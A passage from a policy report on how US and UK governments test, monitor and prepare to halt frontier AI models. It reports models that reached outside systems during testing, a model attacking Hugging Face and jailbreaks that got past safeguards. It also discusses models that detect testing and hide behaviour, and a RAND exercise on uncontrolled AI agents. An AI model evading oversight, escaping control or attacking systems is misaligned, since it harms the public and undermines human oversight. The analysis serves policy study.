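1. **Benchmarks.** The agencies develop a classified process for measuring how good a model is at cyber operations, and set a threshold.
2. **Designation.** The director of the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models", after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, among others.
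3. **Enquiry.** A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies.
4. **Access.** The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government must follow agreed rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
5. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government together choose who else gets early access, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure.

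Under a final clause, nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Officials therefore cannot base a licensing scheme on section 3, though Congress could still create one.

The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 March 2027 and release it publicly in April. The government could have access from 30 January, whereas under the May draft it could have had access from 1 December 2026. The order doesn't say how long the banks should have the model before its public release. The cut therefore shortened the government's time to examine the model, but not necessarily the banks' time to fix their systems.

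The company's staff might have been using the same model since the autumn. If the company never planned to release it, the 30-day window would never start. This is a serious gap for detecting loss of control, because Wasil and colleagues' scenario begins with a model that a company uses internally to speed up its research. A developer could still volunteer such a model, or ask during development whether it met the threshold, but the order gives it little reason to do either.

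The benchmarks leave another gap because they cover only cyber capabilities. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model. CAISI could still test it for biological risks if the company had signed a separate agreement with CAISI.

Section 3 is mixed on the four criteria for telling narrow measures from sweeping ones. It is narrow on two counts, because companies are asked only for access, and only for a limited time. But officials decide which models are covered, using a threshold that outsiders can't check. Any company could work out for itself whether it was covered by Biden's computing threshold, though that threshold was a worse measure of danger.

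### Two different clearinghouses

Section 2 of the order also creates an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", which sounds like the IAPS proposal. Trump gave the Treasury 30 days to form it with the NSA, CISA, AI companies and infrastructure operators. Its members coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm any they find and distribute patches.

The IAPS memo overlaps with several requests on the scored list and isn't a separate item, but it can be compared with the order's clearinghouse using the same method.

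| Element of the IAPS proposal | Does the Treasury-led clearinghouse match it? |
|---|---|
| A central body receives reports and passes them to those who can act | Yes, for software flaws |
| Reports cover the dangerous capabilities of models | No |
| Developers submit the results of their own tests | No |
| Separate working groups handle each danger, including loss of control | No |
| People and companies that report have legal protection | No |

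One of the five elements matches, for a score of 20%. A stricter scorer would give it zero, because reporting a flaw in a hospital's database is very different from reporting that a new model can break into hospitals. The clearinghouse is voluntary for companies, whereas IAPS wanted a legal duty to report.

Together, the order's two sections resemble the cyber example in the IAPS memo more closely than either does alone. Section 3 lets officials learn that a model is good at hacking, and the clearinghouse can help patch the systems the model might attack. The sections provide no equivalent for biological weapons, deception or loss of control. For those risks, the closest thing to the proposed working groups is CAISI's TRAINS Taskforce, whose experts from across government give feedback on CAISI's evaluations.

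The shared word "clearinghouse" is weak evidence that the memo influenced Trump's officials. Kraprayoon and colleagues had based their system on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a long-standing cybersecurity practice in which someone who finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it before telling the public. Officials setting up a body to deal with software flaws would naturally have turned to the same practice.

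### The unpublished framework

A White House official told Axios that the agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the companies hadn't seen details of the finished framework before a White House briefing on 4 August. Semafor expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

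The White House did not plan to publish its framework for testing AI models. The order allows officials to classify the benchmarks, and they also classified the thresholds. But Constantin (2026) pointed out in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework itself isn't classified. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

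Most of what the public knows about Trump's AI framework comes from unnamed sources briefed on the White House meetings. They told Axios that the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and only those with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that "state-of-the-art" had no clear definition.

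Leaving out open models, whose weights anyone can download, is hard to justify on security grounds. If officials find a problem with a closed model after release, its developer can restrict access or add safeguards. The developer of an open model can't recall copies that people have downloaded, so a test before release is the last chance to prevent harm. Many developers of open models are small or foreign and might not take part, which is a practical reason for the exclusion, but the government could have invited the American companies that publish them.

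Companies outside the meetings had trouble working out how to join. In September, sources told Axios they still didn't know how to approach the government, who would review the models or which models qualified. One summed up the official definition of a frontier model as "you know what I mean", according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), which also reported that the framework didn't set a public standard for reporting incidents.

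A coalition of groups from the left and the right called for publication of the AI review framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that secrecy favors large companies, which have read the rules, over competitors that haven't. Small developers can't prepare for a review without seeing its rules, though the White House may not have intended to put them at a disadvantage.

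### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name uses Trump's preferred term for AI. By then, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models being tested had reached outside systems.

According to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

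- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend) during training and use, and prevent it from hacking other systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems are fixed.

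The accord covers more of the loss-of-control problem than Trump's June order. It applies during training, when the government might not yet have access to the model, and it covers what a model does on its own as well as what a criminal could do with it. Its outside auditor resembles the one Illinois law will require from 2028.

It adds little as an early warning system for the government, because the reports go to the company's board and none of the four layers requires the company to tell officials what an auditor finds. A board might decide to warn the government about a dangerous model, but it also has a duty to shareholders, who could lose money if the warning delayed a release.

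The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that writing the measures into law might eventually make sense, which could give a future Congress a useful starting point. Companies would find it harder to call an audit unworkable after promising to have one.

| | CAISI agreements | Framework under the June order | September accord |
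|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the model | CAISI, with experts from other agencies | Federal agencies; the NSA director decides which models qualify | The company and an outside auditor |
| Main dangers | Cyber, biological and chemical | Cyber | Cyber, biological and chemical; misalignment; unintended hacking |
| When | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get access | During training and use |
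| Who learns the results | Government and developer | Government; developers "as appropriate" | The company's board |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

### Testing in Britain

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) started before its American counterpart. Sunak's government founded it in November 2023, and it now describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. It studied more than 30 frontier systems in roughly its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

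AISI tests leading models before and after release. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre and government defence scientists, and developers use its findings to improve their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

One AISI experiment gives some evidence that this cooperation helps. Its testers looked for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting around a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, about a 40-fold increase. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* called this huge progress, but acknowledged that the testers had found some way past the safeguards of every system they tried. A safeguard that takes several hours to break will stop casual users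 but not a determined group. The companies might also have improved their safeguards without AISI's help.

Like CAISI, AISI still needs companies' consent to test their models. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in November 2024 that the government would legislate to make companies' voluntary testing commitments binding. As of early December 2026, ministers have not introduced such a bill. AISI avoided policy recommendations in its trends report, which probably helps AISI keep companies' trust but leaves ministers to decide which findings should worry them.

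When Kyle replaced "Safety" with "Security" in AISI's name in February 2025, he emphasised risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He said AISI's work would not be about freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. Lutnick made a similar-looking change in Washington four months later, but AISI has continued to publish work on loss of control, while CAISI's official list of example risks does not include it.

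#### Why testing may get harder

In May 2026, AISI researchers warned in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) that it might become harder to audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards. They based this assessment partly on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profit organisations.

In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the report, AISI said that the quality of oversight will determine how far people can trust AI systems as they take on longer tasks with more autonomy. A decline in oversight would weaken the case for relying on a short test before release. In Wasil and colleagues' 2024 scenario, a model can detect when it is being tested, and evaluators don't know whether it is hiding something. If real models become more like this one, a test that finds no problems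 will be weaker evidence of safety each year. Testers would then need longer access, more internal information from the company and ways of examining a model that don't depend on what it writes, all of which AISI can only request.

### How the monitoring requests score

Five items on the scored list concern monitoring and early warning.

| Item | Closest official measure | Legal force | Course | Match |
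|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Interviews with company staff (US) | None announced | Absent | Not scored | 0 of 4 |
| 6. Resident inspectors (US) | SAFE AI Act draft | Proposed | Not scored | At least 1 of 3 |
| 7. Checks on frontier models (UK) | AISI's testing | Voluntary | Kept | 2 of 3 |
| 8. A standing watch on advanced AI (US) | CAISI's evaluations; the NSA's threshold | Voluntary | Kept | 1 of 2 |
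| 9. A common test for loss of control (any) | None agreed | Absent | Not scored | 0 of 2 |

AISI matches the two elements of item 7 that call for checks before and after release, but it lacks the element that gives both industry and civil society a role in drafting the requirements. Janjeva and colleagues published their request less than three months before Sunak launched AISI, so it could have had some influence. But Sunak's government had already set up AISI's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, so the idea of a government team to examine models didn't begin with their report.

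Item 8 is harder to score. CAISI tracks the capabilities of American and foreign models, which is much of what the Gladstone plan proposed for an AI Observatory. The plan also included agreed warning signs. A generous scorer could count the NSA's classified threshold as one, which would bring the match to 100%. But the threshold covers only cyber capabilities, and only a small group of officials can know when a model has crossed it.

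The lack of progress on defining loss of control (item 9) is more worrying than the lack of resident inspectors. A definition would cost very little and place no duty on companies. Without one, AISI, CAISI and a developer could examine the same model and disagree about whether its behaviour should alarm them.

### The argument over secret, voluntary tests

The NSA director both approves the standard for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argued that this leaves no outside expert to catch mistakes. For example, if the benchmarks missed a dangerous method of attack, the NSA could clear a model it should have examined more closely.

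Liu proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's national security centre and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models independently. These centres have secure facilities and experienced staff, and don't take money from the developers they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

This would be an improvement, but the centres Liu names work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be less independent of the NSA, whose judgement they would be checking, than of the companies. An extra assessment of each model would also use up part of a 30-day window. The government could reduce the delay by asking the centres to review the benchmarks in advance and check only a sample of the NSA's decisions.

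Liu also complained that the government had published no criteria for trusted partners. Early access to a powerful model can help a bank or software company find flaws in its own systems and get ahead of competitors. Without published criteria, a rejected company couldn't tell whether it had failed a security check or lacked the right connections. Liu wanted NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does, which it could do without revealing anything about the benchmarks.

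There are good reasons to keep the benchmarks secret. Developers could train a model to do well or badly on a test they had seen, which would make the result useless. A published test of hacking skills might show foreign governments which weaknesses American officials worry about most. The NSA also needs secrecy because its knowledge of how foreign hackers work comes partly from intelligence it can't share.

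The main arguments for keeping tests voluntary are speed and trust. CAISI completed its 40 evaluations without waiting for Congress, and developers gave it models with their safeguards removed. They might have been less willing to do so if CAISI had been able to fine them. In a 2024 discussion of which agency should receive reports, Kraprayoon and colleagues similarly noted that companies might have fewer concerns about reporting to the US AI Safety Institute because its parent, NIST, wasn't a regulator.

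Critics disagree about how voluntary the American scheme is. Senator Bernie Sanders said that because it was voluntary, it did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called its voluntarism a "continuing fiction" and worried that officials would use such an open-ended order to gain control over other aspects of AI. Companies that depend on federal contracts and export permissions may find it hard to refuse a request from the NSA.

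The case for publishing the framework is stronger if Thierer is right, because companies would be following something close to a regulation without public comment or a clear way to challenge it in court. If Sanders is right, the scheme will fail with the developer that most needs testing, because a company that expected a bad result could skip the review. The public might never find out, because the government doesn't say which models the review covers.

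## Response plans, exercises and coordination between agencies

If a test or an incident report shows that a model is dangerous, someone has to take charge, find experts, call the developer and perhaps warn other countries. Think tanks urged the US government to settle these arrangements before an emergency. It has ordered several of the arrangements since 2024, but there's little public evidence that it has finished any. The UK has a well-developed system for emergencies in general, but it's unclear how well it covers AI.

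### What the think tanks asked for

In Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, Akash Wasil criticized Biden's 2023 order for telling agencies to look for dangerous capabilities in AI models without saying what to do if they found any. Wasil expected the government's response to be "reactive and rushed" if the Energy Department discovered that a new model could help people build weapons of mass destruction.

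In July 2024, Wasil and colleagues proposed an AI emergency preparedness unit. Wasil wanted to borrow from the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which Congress created after COVID-19. That office advises the president directly, so warnings don't have to pass through a department first. It also clarifies which agencies are responsible for what, runs drills and advises on cooperation with other countries. The proposed unit would do much the same for AI and would also forecast dangerous capabilities.

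Wasil acknowledged that the comparison has limits. Scientists understand viruses much better than they understand frontier models, and AI emergencies differ more from one another than pandemics do. A plan for responding to a terrorist who uses a chatbot to make a pathogen would be little help against a model that copies itself between data centres. This variety makes a single AI playbook less useful but strengthens the case for a permanent office, because somebody has to work out which plan applies.

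CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) put a similar case to an administration that disliked regulation. It argued that preparation would protect the AI industry, since a disaster could set AI back as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power. Its main requests on coordination and response were:

- CAISI leads on AI risks across the government, with enough money to do so.
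- The National Security Council and the White House science office run a working group on AI and national security.
- Officials write contingency plans for particular scenarios.
- Government, companies and non-profit organisations rehearse together regularly.
- Officials review each incident afterwards and learn from it.
- The US discusses how to respond to incidents in real time with other countries, including adversaries.

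CNAS did not make clear who would be in charge during an emergency. CAISI would be the lead agency, but two White House offices would share the working group and CISA's playbooks would guide the technical response. This might work for routine meetings, but a company under attack needs to know whom to call. In July 2026, Hugging Face called the local police after it was attacked.

Whoever took the call would also need specialists. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, by IAPS and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), found that most of the relevant experts work outside government and that officials couldn't bring them in quickly. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face over a single weekend, but even fast-track hiring routinely takes three to six months. A Secret clearance usually takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take more than a year.

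Each of the most promising hiring routes has a drawback. One lets the government split an expert's salary with their usual employer, but excludes for-profit companies. Another admits people from those companies but bars them from doing the work of regular staff. A third allows a wider range of work but no cost-sharing, so an expert from a frontier company might have to take a large pay cut. Many experts also own stock in AI companies, aren't American citizens or have used drugs, any of which can complicate or rule out hiring them.

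The most ambitious of the plan's six recommendations is a national AI reserve corps. The government would vet and clear experts in advance, train them together and call them up for short periods, with pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. A cheaper option is to keep experts on retainer through existing contractors.

Clearing people in advance is the strongest part of the plan because it removes the longest delay. Conflicts of interest are harder to solve. The people who know a dangerous model best usually work for the company that made it. That company would need them too, and the government might be investigating its decisions. Experts from a rival company would have a different conflict.

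### What Washington ordered and what it finished

Since 2024, presidents and Congress have ordered or recommended several parts of a response system.

| Measure | Ordered? | Funded? | Staffed? | Carried out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security memorandum, October 2024 | Yes | From existing budgets | By existing agencies | Partly; Trump rescinded it in June 2026 |
| AI additions to CISA's playbooks, July 2025 | Recommended | No dedicated money announced | By CISA | Unfinished in November 2025; unclear since |
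| AI information-sharing centre, July 2025 | Recommended | No dedicated money announced | Unclear | Unfinished in November 2025; unclear since |
| Pentagon committee on future AI, December 2025 | Yes, by statute | No dedicated budget | No dedicated staff | No public sign of it by 30 June 2026 |
| Reserve of outside AI experts, June 2026 | Yes | Only if Congress provides money | Unclear | Work was due to begin by 3 October 2026; unclear since |

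#### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 mostly divided the work of testing models among agencies. It made the US AI Safety Institute the main contact for developers and assigned classified tests of cyber and nuclear capabilities to the NSA and the Energy Department. If an agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute was to tell the developer. The memorandum gave agencies little guidance on what to do if the developer couldn't fix the problem.

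Trump replaced it on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) called this a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) considered it alongside Trump's order on frontier models, signed three days earlier, and saw a turn from deregulating industry towards security. Both readings fit, since Trump wanted the military to adopt AI faster and wanted that AI to be secure.

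NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" to include preparing for technical malfunctions and attacks on AI systems, but the public text never uses the term again. A classified annex, due by early September, may assign responsibility for it. The memorandum also gave several agencies 120 days to write a joint strategy for managing AI risks. The strategy is meant to keep America's most critical AI systems secure and available, and to set basic security practices for national security agencies.

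The reserve of outside experts is the closest match to a think tank's request, resembling the corps that LawAI and IAPS proposed. But Trump told the government's personnel office only to "initiate efforts to establish" it, and the memorandum doesn't mention advance clearances, pay, job protection or joint training, which would let a reserve respond quickly. The resemblance is weak evidence that the proposal influenced the memorandum, because the armed forces have used reservists for generations.

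Another clause requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or substantially change one without government approval. This protects soldiers if a supplier has a dispute with the Pentagon. But if a model used by the military began to misbehave, its developer might be unable to switch it off, so an official would have to be ready to do it at any hour.

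#### The Action Plan's response measures

In July 2025, Trump's AI Action Plan recommended adding AI to CISA's playbooks for cyber incidents and creating a centre for critical infrastructure operators to share information about AI threats. Four months later, CNAS praised the plan but called it "a high-level blueprint" that left open how agencies would carry it out and under what authority. CNAS was still asking for AI companies to help revise the playbooks and join the centre. The cybersecurity clearinghouse that Trump ordered in June 2026 now covers part of the centre's intended role by sharing information about software flaws.

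A revised cyber playbook would help with many AI incidents, because a victim has to isolate infected machines and preserve evidence whether the attacker is a person or a model. It would help less in dealing with the model itself if that model were running in an American company's data centre, where CISA has no authority to give orders.

#### The committee on future AI

The measure with the firmest legal basis, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), may have the fewest resources. This section of the yearly act in which the US Congress authorises defence spending required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and the act names eleven other senior officials as members. The committee must forecast how AI might approach artificial general intelligence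 (AI that matches people at most intellectual work), plan how the Pentagon would adopt and control such systems, and prepare defences against adversaries who use them.

The duty to plan for human override is useful preparation for loss of control, but the committee's plans concern the Pentagon's own AI and its adversaries' AI. An incident like the one in July 2026, when an American company's model attacked another company, would not fit well into either category.

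Congress set aside no staff or money for the committee. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public evidence by 30 June that it existed or had met. The Pentagon had no duty to announce either, so the committee may have met without public notice. It must meet every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, so it might meet only three or four times before the report is due. Encouragingly, Senator Jim Banks asked the Pentagon in March to brief his staff on its plans. Less encouragingly, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department in a January strategy memo to treat moving too slowly as a bigger danger than imperfectly aligned AI.

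Some members of Congress wanted to go further, and in June the US House of Representatives (2026) published a proposed amendment that would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" in the Pentagon's AI office. This would make AGI preparedness a permanent responsibility, but again only within the Defense Department.

### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercises

RAND's exercises give the best public picture of what officials would miss in a severe loss of control over AI. Smith and colleagues ran the same scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In each two-hour session, 11 to 14 people played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the national security adviser.

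The scenario had two turns:

1. A cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupts the rest of the country, and there are similar attacks abroad. Nobody knows who is responsible.
2. A week later, investigators trace the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

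In the first turn, participants couldn't agree on a response without knowing who had attacked. If the attacker was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter a move against Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the agents spread further. A government would find it very hard to mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation in the same week, so a mistake about the attacker could ruin the response.

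Participants therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested hardening critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. In the second turn, they wanted to strike back at the agents. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In two of the sessions, they also discussed what to tell the public. Some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the response.

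| What participants lacked | Closest public US measure since |
|---|---|
| Quick analysis of an unfamiliar AI model and its origin | CAISI's testing; the planned reserve of experts |
| A way to shut down selected machines and infrastructure, together with the companies that run them | None announced |
| Stronger defences and backups for critical systems | Cybersecurity deadlines in the June 2026 order |
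| A channel to China, set up in advance | None in NSPM-11, which asks for a strategy on working with allies |
| A detailed plan for a rogue AI | None published |

The action in the third row covers only part of what participants wanted. According to the Congressional Research Service, the June order gave officials 30 days to prioritise the cybersecurity of national security systems and the Defense Department's networks. Participants had also wanted backups for finance, food and health care, because they expected the agents to cause damage to those systems that would be hard to repair.

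RAND published its findings on 22 October 2025, three months after the Action Plan, so the published report can't have inspired the plan's response measures. But serving officials had taken part in the exercises and could have brought ideas from them back to their jobs.

The exercises are more useful for finding gaps than for deciding which to fill first. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only one of the four sessions was made up entirely of people with government experience, and another had just one such person. Participants didn't have to pay for anything they asked for, and the scenario in the second turn was so severe that many doubted any response could work. A smaller incident, in which a model had escaped to a few data centres, might have shown more clearly which preparations would change the outcome.

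RAND planned further sessions that would come closer to testing a plan, in which participants would start with some of the missing capabilities or criticise a ready-made playbook. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) reported on another exercise in the series, *Viral Uplift*, and again ended with a list of capabilities and playbooks for the government to develop.

### How the coordination requests score

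All five coordination requests on the scored list were addressed to the US government.

| Item | Closest official measure | Legal force | Course | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10. AI emergency unit | The Pentagon's futures committee | Binding | Kept | 1 of 3 |
| 11. Response plans | AI additions to CISA's playbooks | Voluntary | Unclear | At most 1 of 3 |
| 12. Emergency drills | CISA's exercises in 2024 | Voluntary | Unclear | 1 of 2 |
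| 13. Division of responsibility | The 2024 memorandum | Binding | Revoked | 0 or 1 of 1 |
| 14. Links with other countries | US-China statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Voluntary | Unclear | At least 1 of 3 |

The futures committee must forecast AI's capabilities, which is one of the three elements of item 10. It coordinates offices within one department and has no duty to alert the president's advisers. The playbooks would give guidance on first actions, but the Action Plan didn't ask for AI scenarios or triggers for activating a plan.

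CISA ran two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents with companies in 2024, and in January 2025 it published a playbook for sharing information about such incidents. This counts as revising plans after a drill, but two exercises are not a regular programme. The first exercise took place in June 2024, a month before Wasil and colleagues published their request, so their paper can't have prompted it.

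Whether item 13 was adopted depends on how strictly one reads it. Wasil and colleagues wanted agencies to have clear roles in an emergency, but the clear roles that the 2024 memorandum gave them were in testing. Trump rescinded the memorandum. Some of the division of work survived because the Commerce Department had already made CAISI the industry's main contact for testing.

On item 14, Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement sets a red line for AI, but it would do little to help with a model spreading through civilian networks.

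### Britain's emergency system

The British government has the kind of emergency planning system that American think tanks were asking for, although it was built for dangers other than AI. According to the Resilience Action Plan (UK Government, 2025), a lead department plans for each danger in the National Security Risk Assessment, a mostly classified account of the most serious acute risks. The Cabinet Office shares the lead on dangers that could affect the whole of society. Officials update the assessment several times a year, and eight panels of outside experts challenge it. The government also has a national programme of exercises and an academy that can train up to 4,000 people a year.

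Whether an AI emergency gets its own plan therefore depends on how officials classify it. The National Risk Register, the public version of the assessment, described AI in 2023 as a chronic risk, one that does damage gradually. The January 2025 edition listed acute risks and had no separate entry for AI. According to the Action Plan, governments tend to deal with chronic risks by changing policy rather than mounting an emergency response.

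That approach makes sense for AI's slow effects on jobs or public debate, but a model that escapes from a laboratory over a weekend is an acute danger. Existing plans would cover some of the consequences, since a hospital that loses its computers needs the same backups whether a person or a model attacked it. They wouldn't cover how to find and contain the model. The classified assessment might include such a scenario, but nobody outside government can check.

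Burnham announced his Cabinet committee on AI on 30 November 2026, days after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. He said there was evidence that AI had assisted the attack, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A committee led by the prime minister can settle arguments between departments quickly. But the Prime Minister's Office said the committee's purpose was both to seize AI's opportunities and to manage AI safely, and those aims will sometimes conflict. The announcement named no other members and set no deadline for an emergency plan.

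In July, the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced another new body at the centre of government, a prime minister's AI taskforce under Lord Vallance. The taskforce focuses mainly on using AI to change how government works. Neither it nor the committee has a published role in a crisis, so COBR would presumably still run the response.

Burnham's other measures were more concrete. The Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of an earlier £200 million. He also ordered an investigation into the DWP attack, a review of its lessons for other departments and a rapid check of every department's cyber defences. These steps are close to the review after each incident that CNAS wanted in Washington. By early December it was too soon to know what the reviews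 had found.

The attack also exposed a gap in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Ministers have promised only to review whether its rules should cover government services such as the DWP.

Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, when the UK holds the group's presidency. One of its four principles is that developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other governments. Shared principles might make it easier to cooperate in an emergency, but each government would still need to know whom to contact in the others.

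By the same four tests as the American measures, Britain's general resilience system has been ordered, funded and staffed, and is in use, but its coverage of AI is unclear. The Cabinet committee has been ordered and has a chair. Neither can give ministers new legal powers over AI companies.

### Why coordination is easy to announce and hard to prove

A president or prime minister can create a committee in an afternoon without a vote, and companies have no reason to lobby against it because it requires nothing of them. Hiring people and making departments practise together takes months and competes with their other work. By the time anyone could check the results, the press has turned to other subjects and the minister may have left the post.

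The existence of an oversight office does not show that it has the staff to do its job. In 2022, for example, the Pentagon gave an office the job of overseeing the military's responsible use of AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that Congress's auditors found the office had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

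A year without a disaster is little evidence that a response plan works, because good and bad plans look the same until someone uses them. Governments have good reasons to keep their plans secret, since an attacker who knew which networks officials would cut off first could prepare for it. But secrecy can also hide the fact that a plan is unfinished.

Even a realistic drill is useful only if officials fix the problems it reveals. In 2016 the British government rehearsed a severe flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and found serious weaknesses, but it had fixed only some of them by the time COVID-19 arrived. In the Resilience Action Plan, the government admits that it "was not as prepared as it should have been".

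Governments could publish better evidence without revealing how they would respond:

- confirmation from frontier companies that they have an emergency contact in government who answers at night and at weekends
- the time it took, in an unannounced drill, to reach a senior official and get experts working on the model
- the number of outside experts who already have clearances, and how many reported for duty in a test call-up
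- a list of the failures each exercise found, with a later check by independent auditors on whether officials fixed them.

The times matter most because they show whether the parts of a plan fit together. For example, if the reserve took ten days to assemble, it could not help with the 48-hour order to halt a model in Wasil and colleagues' scenario.

In the US, the law requires the Pentagon to publish the unclassified part of the futures committee's report, which could provide early evidence, at least of whether the committee has begun its work.

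## US proposals for power to halt an AI model

As of early December 2026, no federal statute and none of the three state laws on frontier AI expressly lets an official order a company to stop a frontier model. Officials would have to interpret an older law broadly, persuade a judge to order the halt, or rely on the company's cooperation. Since July 2026, members of Congress, California's governor and an AI company have all proposed firmer authority.

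### What officials can do under existing law

Export controls have already led a company to take frontier models offline. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, after the Commerce Department restricted them. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it find software flaws and show how to exploit them, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

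The controls stopped Americans from using the models only by accident. A company with better identity checks could have kept serving its American customers, and the controls would have done little about a model that only American staff used. They still showed every developer that Commerce could make a release very expensive at short notice.

That may be why Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a licensing law would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, even though Trump's June order disclaims any power to require licences. Scribner (2026) reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* that Trump has said we "always have something to stop them". If Trump meant a legal power, it would have to come from laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

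| Law | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Commerce can require a licence before foreigners get access to a technology | Doesn't cover Americans using a model in the US |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | The president can block transactions involving foreign interests during a declared emergency | The threat must come at least substantially from abroad |
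| Defense Production Act (1950) | The president can direct materials, services and facilities towards national defence | Congress designed it to get things made, and must keep renewing much of it |
| Communications Act of 1934, section 706 | The president can close wire communication facilities | Requires a war or threat of war; might not cover a data centre |

A government lawyer could build an argument from any of these, but if an American model malfunctioned in an American data centre, the company's lawyers would have a good answer to each. Arguing the case would also take time that officials might not have.

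Cutting off the electricity wouldn't avoid the legal problem. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper, found that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough. Many data centres also have backup power, which kept some running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. Colgan and colleagues thought a court order was the realistic route if the companies involved wouldn't act voluntarily.

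### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July. It would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so:

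1. The Secretary, acting through the director of CISA, consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determines that a "covered incident" has occurred.
2. The Secretary orders the company to take action in proportion to the incident, up to a full shutdown.
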